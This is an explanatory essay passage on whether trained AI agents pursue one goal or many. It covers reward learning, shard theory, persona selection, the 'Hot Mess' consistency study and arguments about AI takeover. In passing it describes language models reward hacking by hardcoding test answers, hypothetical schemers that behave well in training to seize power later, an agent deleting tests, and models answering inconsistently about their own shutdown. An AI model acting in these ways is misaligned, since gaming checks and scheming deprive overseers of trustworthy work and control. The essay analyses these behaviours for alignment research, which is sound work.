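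His essay concerns "policy gradient" methods, which work as follows. The network takes in a situation s and assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. The program picks an action using these probabilities, and a reward R arrives. For each adjustable number θ in the network, the algorithm then calculates how a small increase in θ would have affected the probability of the action it took. It changes θ accordingly:

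change in θ = α × R × (the rate at which log π(a | s) rises with θ),

where α is a number that sets the size of the step. The reward appears only as a multiplier in this formula. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or have any concept of it.

Take a robot that gets a reward of 1 for picking up trash. Suppose its network contains two signals. T is 1 when there is trash in front of it, and S is 1 when it expects that grabbing will raise its score. Its probability of grabbing is

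P(grab) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uT + vS)),

where u and v are the numbers that training adjusts. Both start at 0, so the robot grabs half the time. With α set to 1, a rewarded grab raises u by (1 − P) × T and v by (1 − P) × S.

When the robot sees trash and is not thinking about its score, T is 1 and S is 0. The first rewarded grab raises u to 0.5 and leaves v at 0. The robot now grabs trash 62 percent of the time, and 71 percent after a second reward. It is acquiring a learned drive, a tendency that training has built into an agent and that moves it directly, without reference to a further goal. A button that raised its score would not appeal to the robot, because v is still 0.

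But if the robot also expects a higher score when it grabs, then S is 1 and both numbers rise by 0.5. Part of its tendency to grab now comes from the expected score, and this part would carry over to pressing the button. Turner describes the same two possibilities with pizza. If you go out for pizza to see your friends, the pleasure of eating it strengthens that motive, but if you go because you expect the pizza to be rewarding, the pleasure makes you more interested in reward.

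Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The original claim is not true in general, and the robot is one counterexample. Before the first grab, v was 0, so the robot's thought about its score had no effect on what it did. The reward gave that thought an influence anyway, just because it was present at the time.

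Training selects for getting a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a particular object, and that is the only red object around, then training equally favors wanting the reward, wanting the object and wanting to reach red things. This answers the objection that training should end with an agent that wants reward, but it doesn't show that the robot will have many drives.

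Turner's argument also relies on the order in which an agent learns things. Early in training, the robot learns to recognize trash, go to it and put it away. By the time it understands that a button controls its rewards, it may already care about putting trash away. It could then work out that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that it would put away less trash as a result. It would therefore leave the button alone. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

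This view is plausible for an agent that starts as an untrained network. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when training starts with a language model, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan ahead. He also raised a difficulty, which is that tasks as different as solving a maze and writing a sonnet can both earn a reward. If an agent trains on ten equally common kinds of task, a tenth of its successes strengthen its thoughts about mazes, while all of them can strengthen its thoughts about reward.

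I would count this as the most serious problem for the argument, because developers now train models on a very wide range of tasks.

Humans don't fit the argument perfectly. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating it than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. He expects trained agents to care somewhat about reward too, but not as their main motive.

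Readers have since asked Turner whether "reward hacking" refutes him. Language models often hack rewards, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. He replies that the model has found a solution its developers didn't intend, and that this is different from wanting reward for its own sake. That distinction is real, but an agent that did want reward would also cheat on the tests, so the cheating doesn't show which kind of agent the model is.

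### Shard theory

Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory in 2022. A "shard" is a group of tendencies that were learned from similar rewards and become active in similar situations. A baby that has often enjoyed juice will have a juice shard, which at first may only make the baby reach for a cup it can see. Once the child can plan, the same shard may lead it to drag a chair to the fridge.

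According to shard theory, a person's values consist of many shards, each of which favors some plans and opposes others. Someone might choose a walk in the park over a bar because she likes company, is fond of her dog and wants to get up early the next day. On this view, her choice is what it appears to be, a compromise among several values.

An agent with one goal may make the same choices as one with many motives. The paperclip maker, for example, divides its time among acquiring steel and energy, doing research and building trust. The two kinds of agent may behave differently when circumstances change. A farmer who kept chickens only for the money will sell them when he retires, but one who has become fond of them may keep them at a loss.

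Shard theory explains several familiar things about people, such as why someone can be devoted to his dog without thinking about it all day at work. But the theory is informal, and much of its appeal comes from human examples. Human brains and artificial networks also start out and learn differently, so the theory's success with people is only moderate evidence about AI.

### How a means becomes an end

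The shopper who put his keys back after hearing about the earthquake behaved as an ideal agent should. People often don't. John Stuart Mill observed that people who first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself.

A trained network could change in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a factory robot fetches steel only after checking whether steel would help it make paperclips, and the check gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. If steel always helps during training, a robot that always fetches it without checking is right every time, while one that checks is right 98 percent of the time. The check also uses computation that the network could use for something else. For both reasons, training will tend to weaken the check.

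In a factory that needs steel only half the time, the careful robot still makes the right choice in 98 percent of cases, while the other does so in 50 percent. The second robot wants steel whether or not it helps make paperclips, so it has come to pursue a means for its own sake.

If steel had been useless in more than 2 percent of the training cases, the check would have been worth doing. So means are most likely to become ends when they are useful in almost all training cases. Acquiring information, keeping options open, and pleasing whoever assigns the grades might be such means. Varied training makes other means less likely to become ends, because it includes more cases where they don't work.

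Developers can also reward a means directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, someone who wants correct code might give extra points for clear comments, because careful programmers usually write them. An AI trained on this score gets points for comments even when they don't improve the code, so it may learn to want comments as well as correct code.

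In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a hypothetical AI whose instrumental strategies have become mixed with its terminal preferences, giving it one drive a bit like curiosity and another a bit like a wish to conserve nature. Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares can therefore accept that an AI might have many motives, but they deny that this would make it safe.

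### Motives from human writing

Amodei expects language models to have many motives because they learn from human writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he discusses the argument that an AI trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with all of them, and will therefore seek power over humans. He thinks this argument rests on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". A consequentialist agent, in this sense, chooses its actions purely by their results.

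Amodei says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". In his account, a model first learns to predict a huge amount of mostly human text, a stage called pre-training, and picks up many different humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", along the way. Post-training, when developers shape a model's behavior, is thought to select one or more of these personas more than it gives the model a completely new goal. He adds that post-training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't necessarily have to work out its methods from its goals.

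This last claim is separate from the one about personas. A consequentialist coding agent that cared only about passing its tests would delete a difficult test if it expected to get away with it. But developers can also grade the way an agent works, for instance by marking it down for deleting tests and rewarding it for asking permission. It may then ask permission out of a learned disposition, without first calculating that asking will pay. (It may also just have learned that graders don't like surprises.)

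Amodei bases his argument on how developers train models and doesn't infer many motives from varied behavior alone. An AI that learned to run a factory entirely by trial and error, without reading anything, might behave in very varied ways, but his argument would give no reason to think it had humanlike motives.

He does not conclude that models with many motives are safe. He suggests that a model could pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, much as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they like the mastermind's goals.

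### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, describes in more detail how a model could inherit motives. They don't claim that the idea is new.

During pre-training, a model has to continue all kinds of text. In one example, a woman called Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been quietly trying to get it himself. To continue this story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. By predicting many such texts, it learns to simulate many different characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. A persona is one of these characters, with its own typical motives and manner.

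In post-training, developers take conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies are closer to what they want. According to the researchers, the model treats each reply as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The forum version of *The Persona Selection Model* says that pre-training gives the model a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, and post-training makes the hypotheses that predicted the approved replies more probable.

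For example, suppose developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions secret, and a user asks what they are. The Assistant could say that it doesn't know, which is false, or that it can't say. Suppose the model starts out 90 percent confident that the Assistant is honest and 10 percent confident that it lies when that is convenient. An honest character would give the false reply 1 percent of the time, and a convenient liar would give it 50 percent of the time. If developers train the model on the false reply, the probability that the Assistant is a liar becomes

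(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about 85 percent.

Training the model on "I can't say", which the honest character would say 90 percent of the time and the liar 40 percent, lowers the probability of a liar to about 5 percent. A dishonest reply would also keep the secret, but it would teach the model something different about the Assistant's character, so Marks and colleagues recommend the honest one. They also think that treating post-training purely as updating on evidence goes somewhat beyond what researchers have observed.

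Characters in human writing have many motives, so an AI that plays one would presumably have many too. An honest and conscientious Assistant might want to help the user, avoid harming other people, get the facts right and admit its mistakes. Developers wouldn't have to create each of these motives separately, because they usually occur together in the kind of person the model has learned to imitate.

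The researchers give two main reasons to expect post-training to work with existing characters instead of building a new agent. First, many AI developers think post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Second, developers ask for things that a helpful and knowledgeable person might say, so using an existing character is an easy way for a network to produce the right replies. Evolution similarly modifies existing structures, as in the forelimbs of different vertebrates, which are modified versions of the same set of bones. Experiments also support the account. In some, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior changed a model's character much more broadly.

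Human writing also includes obsessive characters such as Captain Ahab, so inheriting a persona from it doesn't guarantee balanced motives. On this account, the conversation so far can also change which persona the model plays, so the Assistant need not always be the same character.

### Whether the persona's motives are the model's

A persona's many motives may be only performed, as when an actor who isn't generous plays a generous man. Whether they count as real depends on what else is happening in the model, and Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities.

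In the "operating system" view, the language model is like a computer running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. The computer has no goals, so all the goals guiding the system's behavior are the Assistant's. If many motives determine what the Assistant does in new situations, those motives are about as real as they could be in such a system.

In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. It could stop if other behavior served them better. The Assistant might therefore seem to love poetry, honesty and its users even if the model had only one terminal goal.

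A third possibility, the "router" view, lies between these. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that detects when a user is losing interest and switches to a different persona, such as a comforting friend, a witty critic or an eager tutor. Each persona would have real motives of its own, and none would need to want engagement, but the system as a whole would still pursue it. The number of goals the system has would then depend on whether we count the personas' motives or the single objective that determines which persona appears.

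The researchers don't know how much of a model's behavior its persona explains. They think much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any persona, as happens when a network learns chess from scratch through reinforcement learning. Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but the researchers' impression was that the persona account remained just as useful for predicting models' behavior.

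### Whether the number of wants matters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Amodei by circulating a passage by Yudkowsky about the paperclip maximizer. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it and calls Amodei's description of his opponents a strawman.

Yudkowsky writes that the paperclip maximizer isn't "monomaniacally focused" on paperclips. He says he and others described an AI that wanted one thing because that is easier to explain, and because an AI that wanted two things, or a hundred, would lead to the same results.

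Amodei's description does resemble something that people at MIRI had said. An essay published by MIRI (2023) predicts that an AI that has fully become a superintelligence will be "oriented around a particular goal", at least in how it behaves. But this is a prediction about an AI that has already ironed out its inconsistencies, and a "particular goal" could have many parts. It isn't an assumption that AI models have had one narrow goal all along. (Mowshowitz likewise expects models' psychological complexity to fall away as they become more capable.)

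In Yudkowsky's passage, an AI gives 2 points to each paperclip, 3 to each staple and 1,000 to each giant mechanical clock. Suppose a paperclip takes a gram of metal, a staple takes 0.03 grams and a clock takes a tonne. A gram of metal is then worth 2 points as a paperclip, 100 points as staples and 0.001 points as part of a clock. If the points simply add up, the AI will make only staples and will seem obsessed with them to anyone watching, even though it also values paperclips and clocks.

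He adds that the value of each thing would level off at some rate as the AI got more of it. If each thing's value grows with the logarithm of the metal used for it, and the weights are still 2, 3 and 1,000, the AI does best by putting 0.2 percent of its metal into paperclips, 0.3 percent into staples and 99.5 percent into clocks. Humans get nothing whether or not value levels off, and adding a hundred more kinds of office equipment to the list wouldn't help them.

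If human welfare were added to the second AI's list with a weight of 1, it would get about 0.1 percent of the resources, which in a galaxy with at least 100 billion stars would be at least 100 million stars. With the first AI's way of adding up points, human welfare would still get nothing unless it was worth more per gram than staples. So Yudkowsky is right that having more wants doesn't by itself make an AI safer, but safety depends a great deal on what the wants are and how the AI trades them off.

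He agrees that the content matters. Elsewhere in the post, he says the argument depends only on the AI not wanting a future full of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about each other. He puts the chance that an uncontrolled AI would want such a future at about zero, whether it has one want or a thousand.

How much the number of wants matters depends on how likely each one is to be the right kind of concern for people. If each of n wants independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a hundred wants, that chance is practically zero (one in ten billion) if p is one in a trillion, but 63 percent if p is 1 percent.

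A tiny p makes sense if an AI's wants are like random picks from everything an AI could want. Amodei disputes that premise because he thinks models get many of their motives from human writing, where concern for other people is common. Motives that come as part of a human character also aren't independent. A kind character will probably have several motives that involve other people's welfare, while a cruel one may have none.

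Yudkowsky also answers this with an analogy. Monkeys typing at random have practically no chance of producing Shakespeare. Following the letter patterns of English would make them far more likely to succeed, but the chance would still be practically zero. Similarly, learning from human text could make an AI much more likely to have human values without making it likely. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the chance of an AI having human values is small. Language models also produce text from probabilities, and they can recite Hamlet's soliloquies because they have learned far more about English than its letter patterns. That doesn't show that the chance is large either, because an AI could know what people value without valuing it.

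*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives a more detailed reason for pessimism: an AI might care about people in the wrong way. An AI that wanted people to get what they want could grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it could count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could also interfere, leading it to preserve humans but edit them to suit its tastes, just as humans who love nature might edit mosquitoes that kill children.

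These examples are most convincing for an AI that has picked up concern for humans as an isolated preference. According to the same page, people seldom think of such outcomes because they usually deal with other humans, who share very many of their values. A model that inherited a whole humane character would share many of those values too, and would presumably see what was wrong with the nematode plan.

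Still, the copy of our motives might be imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that cares about everything good except novelty, and so makes people repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but it shows that a mind could share nearly all of our motives and still do something terrible if it had enough power. They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it could have many other reasons to act that way.

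How close the copy has to be depends partly on what people need from the AI. An AI that will reshape the world without asking anyone needs very good values. One that accepts correction and doesn't try to take control could have stranger motives and do much less damage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticizes one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

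## The view that there may be no goal behind the behavior

A paperclip maximizer has one goal, and Yudkowsky's AI, which pursues paperclips, staples and clocks, has three. Asking whether an agent has one goal or many assumes that it has goals, but some complicated systems may not have any.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that a program can choose actions without searching through alternatives and rating their results. For example, a program could answer each customer's email by finding the most similar email in the company's archive and sending the reply that a clerk once gave to it. It would apologize to some customers, joke with others and refuse a few refunds, even though no part of it would represent a goal.

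Shah responds to arguments that a rational agent must maximize expected utility because others could otherwise exploit it, for instance by offering it a series of trades that leave it with what it started with and less money. These arguments show how an agent with preferences should act, but they can't show that every intelligent system has preferences. Shah still thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

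### Planning without a fixed goal

The email program doesn't plan, but many AI systems do. A chain of means has to end somewhere, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that planning requires a permanent terminal goal. Nostalgebraist criticizes the idea of the "wrapper-mind", an agent with one fixed goal on the outside and everything else, such as its knowledge and skills, inside and serving that goal.

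An agent needs an end to plan, but it can adopt an end for a while and then drop it. Someone may try very hard to win a game of chess, then plan a dinner, then help a neighbor fix a boiler. She reasons from ends to means each time, perhaps brilliantly, but she need not have taken up all three ends to serve some further goal. She can also ask whether an end is worth having, and change her mind. An agent needs some utility function U whenever it applies the expected-utility formula, but U can differ each time.

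An agent like this might undo its own work, building a shed on Monday and demolishing it on Tuesday. Bostrom's argument that agents will try to keep their present goals applies only if the agent's present goal extends to tomorrow. A chess player who wants to win this game can still do so even if she will have no interest in chess next week.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), raise a related doubt about whether networks contain inner goals. Their main target is an argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific one, so there are more ways for training to produce a schemer. They reject this kind of counting altogether.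 Belrose later explained that their case against inner goals was a fallback for readers who still accepted some version of the counting.

The fallback targets "goal realism", the view that an AI's goal is something inside it that explains its behavior. Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism". On this view, an AI learns many rules of thumb that become active in different situations, and people may find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal.

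One argument for this view is that a network with a "goal slot", whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same, would be inefficient. It would have to store information that is useless for its present goal but might help with another, and give up shortcuts that work only for its present goal. Training on a particular set of tasks would usually favor the shortcuts.

They also argue that a system's explicit objective may not describe what it does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, the planner might pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be unlikely to pick one that involves blackmailing the hospital's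 administrator, because the classifier was trained on past plans and there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an especially low estimate.

This is a good argument against assuming that a whole system will cleverly pursue an objective just because one of its parts is labeled "objective." It is less convincing for a system that can predict the effects of its actions and search among them, because that system could find clever ways to lower the estimate.

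Carlsmith describes a range of possibilities between these two views. An agent with "clean" goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine that could pursue a different goal just as well. An agent with "messy" goal-directedness has a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills. He associates messiness with being "sphex-ish", after a wasp that is said to inspect its burrow again every time someone moves its prey a few inches.

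Carlsmith thinks humans fall somewhere between reasoning explicitly about means and ends and following rules of thumb. People can often work out a decent way to do an unfamiliar task once it is described to them, so they must have something like a general ability to find means to an end. But they also grab cookies because they happen to walk past the jar, and an experienced bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about every trade. Varied tasks favor explicit reasoning, while the need for speed in a familiar setting favors rules of thumb.

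*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one agent still pursued its goal when the researchers altered its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an instrumental goal first. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected its behavior.

Carlsmith illustrates how values and skills can mix with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so he can donate them to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but he enjoys doing the farm's work efficiently. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob will hesitate and feel sick. Bob's compassion is part of both his motives and his ability to do the job. If an AI's motives and abilities are mixed in this way, it may have no exact number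 of goals, just as a range has no exact number of hills. Carlsmith adds that such a messy agent could still seek power, as some humans do.

### Goals that are hard to replace

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals with an analogy to genes. Suppose a biologist called the genes for chlorophyll "terminal" and a plant's other genes "instrumental". This would make some correct predictions, because chlorophyll genes hardly ever change, and other genes tend to evolve in ways that help pass the chlorophyll genes on. But chlorophyll genes are stable because they came early and a great many later genes depend on them, not because evolution favors chlorophyll for its own sake. A plant could hardly replace them without breaking everything that depends on them.

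Ngo thinks human goals develop similarly. A child starts with a few early values and finds strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. One could then describe a person's goals by which ones have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without sorting them into terminal and instrumental goals.

One objection is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs in a way that terminal goals don't, as with the shopper who put back his car keys. People also do some jobs for decades without growing to love them. So the distinction is useful in clear cases, but Ngo's suggestion is more helpful for cases in between, such as a scientist who took up research to make a living and would now find it very hard to give up. If most of an agent's goals are like that, the number of terminal goals it has depends on how hard a goal must be to replace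 before we call it terminal.

### Goals as good predictions

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a messy system can still have goals. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes the "intentional stance", a method of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. According to Dennett, if this method predicts a thing's behavior reliably and in great detail, the thing really has beliefs and desires. He writes in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that this holds for any such system "whatever its innards".

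Dennett argues that this does not give goals to everything. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay put, so treating it as an agent doesn't help us predict it any better. It does help with a chess program, whose moves we can often guess by asking what would help it win.

Dennett also denies that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If the Martians didn't notice that countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order, they would have missed a real pattern. For Dennett, whether the broker's brain contains a matching pattern is a separate question, and doubting that it does is no reason to doubt the pattern in his behavior.

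On this view, the number of goals an agent has is the number we should ascribe to it to predict its behavior best. Dennett accepts that two quite different interpretations may be about equally good, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly ever matters for humans, because their behavior is so rich that few interpretations fit all of it.

The possibility that there is no goal behind the behavior may matter more for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we know fairly well what animals want, so we can work out what they believe from what they do. If a dog ignores a sausage, it probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it wants and what it believes. If it gives a wrong answer, it may not know the right one, or it may have some reason to hide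 it.

### How consistently models fail

Dennett's method works only on fairly consistent behavior. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent language models are when they fail. A model that steadily pursues the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong outcome, while a "hot mess" should fail in a different way each time.

They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

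error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes nearly average out.

Suppose two coding agents each fail 20 percent of ten tests. The first agent always fails the same two tests, so its variance is 0 and so is its error-incoherence. The second passes each of the ten tests in 24 out of 30 attempts. For each test, its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.16 / 0.2, or 80 percent. (The first agent needn't have a bad goal. It may simply not know how to do what those two tests require.)

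The main models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed real software problems, and responded to safety questions on subjects such as their own survival. On every kind of task, their errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

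*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one, whichever model produces it. This is a reasonable doubt about the cause, but long reasoning would make errors less predictable under either explanation.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they improved more at targeting the lowest point than at reaching it reliably. The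 study also reports a 2023 survey in which only 11 people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

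RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A model that almost never failed would count as extremely incoherent if its few errors were random, even though it could be very good at pursuing a goal. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, called the result on task length extremely robust and the one on model size complex. He also stressed that the measure concerns a model's errors, not how consistent it is when it succeeds.

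### Variety that is only noise

Varied behavior can come from many values or from the skilled pursuit of one, but the study suggests that some of it may have no goal behind it. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable. Someone who saw one answer might conclude that the model wanted to survive, and someone who saw several might conclude that it was thoughtfully balancing survival against obedience. Neither conclusion follows when the answers vary this much in response to the same question.

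Repeating the same situation helps to separate noise from other variety, because

total variance = variance between situations + average variance within a situation.

Suppose an assistant jokes in 30 percent of its replies, for a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it jokes exactly when the user's message is lighthearted, all of the variance is between situations. If it has a 30 percent chance of joking whatever the message, all of the variance is within situations, and it is as likely to joke when the user writes about a funeral as when the user writes about a party. An agent that valued humor wouldn't joke at random like this, and neither would one that used jokes to please people.

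Variation within a situation can be meaningful. A good poker player bluffs at random because a predictable player loses money, and someone torn between two jobs may prefer a different one each morning. But we would need further evidence to show that an AI is like either of them. The study also didn't count all variety as noise. If an agent fixes a bug in two different ways and both pass every test, it has made no errors.

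### Staying on course through a long task

Noise can't explain how an agent finishes a long task. Suppose moving a company's database takes 200 steps, and the agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. It succeeds only 13 percent of the time if every mistake ruins the task, but 90 percent of the time if it notices and repairs 95 percent of its mistakes. To make those repairs, it has to respond throughout the task to the difference between how things are going and how they should end up.

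A reader of RobertM's essay used a similar point to dismiss the whole debate. The reader argued that an AI must stay coherent through long chains of steps to solve new problems, and that AI companies are trying to build this ability. Another reader replied that people get better at their projects without having one project that all the others serve.

Both points seem right. An agent that keeps returning to the same outcome after unexpected setbacks has a goal in Dennett's sense, even if a tangle of rules of thumb produces the behavior. This is a strong reply to the idea that a very capable agent might have no goals while it works. But two days of persistence are evidence only of a goal that lasts two days. The same model might spend the next two days planning a wedding just as persistently. Its users supplied both goals, and it could do the work without a further goal that explains why it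 pursued them. A reward-seeker would have such a further goal, and might do both jobs in exactly the same way.

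## What agents trained on a single objective have done

Silver, Singh and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single objective should lead to varied behavior if the agent's environment is complicated enough. They hypothesized that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise because they help an agent collect reward.

"Reward Is Enough" describes a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. It needs perception to find good nuts, motor control to handle them, planning to decide where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where its nuts are, so that other animals don't steal them. The paper also describes a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. The robot has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, follow conversations well enough to predict the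 next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that the abilities will appear even when they aren't rewarded directly. The hypothesis would be trivial if it meant only that a designer can get almost any behavior by rewarding exactly that behavior. They suggest that an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, quarry new pebbles and build a corporation. They also think many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, so the choice of reward may not matter much.

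The squirrel and robot examples show what a successful agent would need, but not that an agent would learn it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters assert it repeatedly without offering specific evidence. That criticism is fair for the squirrel example, but Silver and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, it discovered new openings and learned to balance attack against defense. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe.

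In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) think a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't account for all of natural intelligence, because animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and how much an animal values food compared with water depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. They accept that a scalar reward can lead an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate others and develop a basic language.

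Changing priorities are weak evidence of separate drives, since the paperclip maker also loses interest in steel when it has enough. Animals' separate sensors and signals for different needs are stronger evidence. For salt alone, animals have taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. This supports the view that animals have many drives, but it doesn't show that an agent without them would behave narrowly.

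Vamplew and colleagues also raise a mathematical objection. Designers often combine several aims by adding them up with a weight on each, but some reasonable compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. Suppose a city can give its northern district 10 new buses, give its southern district 10, or give each district 4. If the two districts' weights add up to 1, the even plan always scores 4, while one of the other plans always scores at least 5. A council that wanted to be fair could instead multiply the two districts' bus numbers, which gives 16 for the even plan and 0 for the others. The product is still one number, so the objection applies to weighted sums and not to every scalar reward.

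### When several aims fit into one reward

Some preferences can't be combined into one number. The reward hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as preferences between histories, meaning everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. It proves that a reward for each step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

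One example is a taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A single objective can capture that balance only if the preferences behind it meet certain conditions. Two of these are that the preferences compare every pair of options, though they may rate two options equally, and that they do not go in a circle.

The third condition, continuity, says that if arriving on time is better than arriving late, and arriving late is better than crashing, then some gamble between arriving on time and crashing must be exactly as good as arriving late for certain. Suppose the taxi gets 10 points for arriving on time, 9 for arriving late and −1,000,000 for crashing. It will accept a crash risk of up to about one in a million to avoid being late. No reward of this kind can express the preference of a passenger who would accept no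 extra risk of crashing, however small.

The next condition is independence, which requires that a preference stay the same when both options are mixed equally with a third. A limit on an average can violate this condition. Suppose the taxi must go as fast as possible but use no more than 10 units of energy on average. The fast route uses 12 units and the slow one uses 8, so the taxi prefers the slow one. Now let a coin toss decide whether it makes this trip or an easy one that uses 4 units. Taking the fast route would then average 8 units, which is within the limit, so the taxi prefers the fast route.

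The last condition is that a step may reduce the importance of everything after it by a fixed factor but may not change which future is better. In symbols,

u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future),

where u is how much the agent values a history, r is the reward for the step and γ is a discount factor that can differ from step to step. The robot that must light lamps of the same color in two rooms breaks this condition. After a red lamp it should prefer red, and after a blue lamp it should prefer blue. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the other four conditions are enough.

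So a designer can often combine safety, punctuality and economy in one reward. The theorem doesn't show whether a reward for one simple thing leads to varied behavior.

### Hide-and-seek

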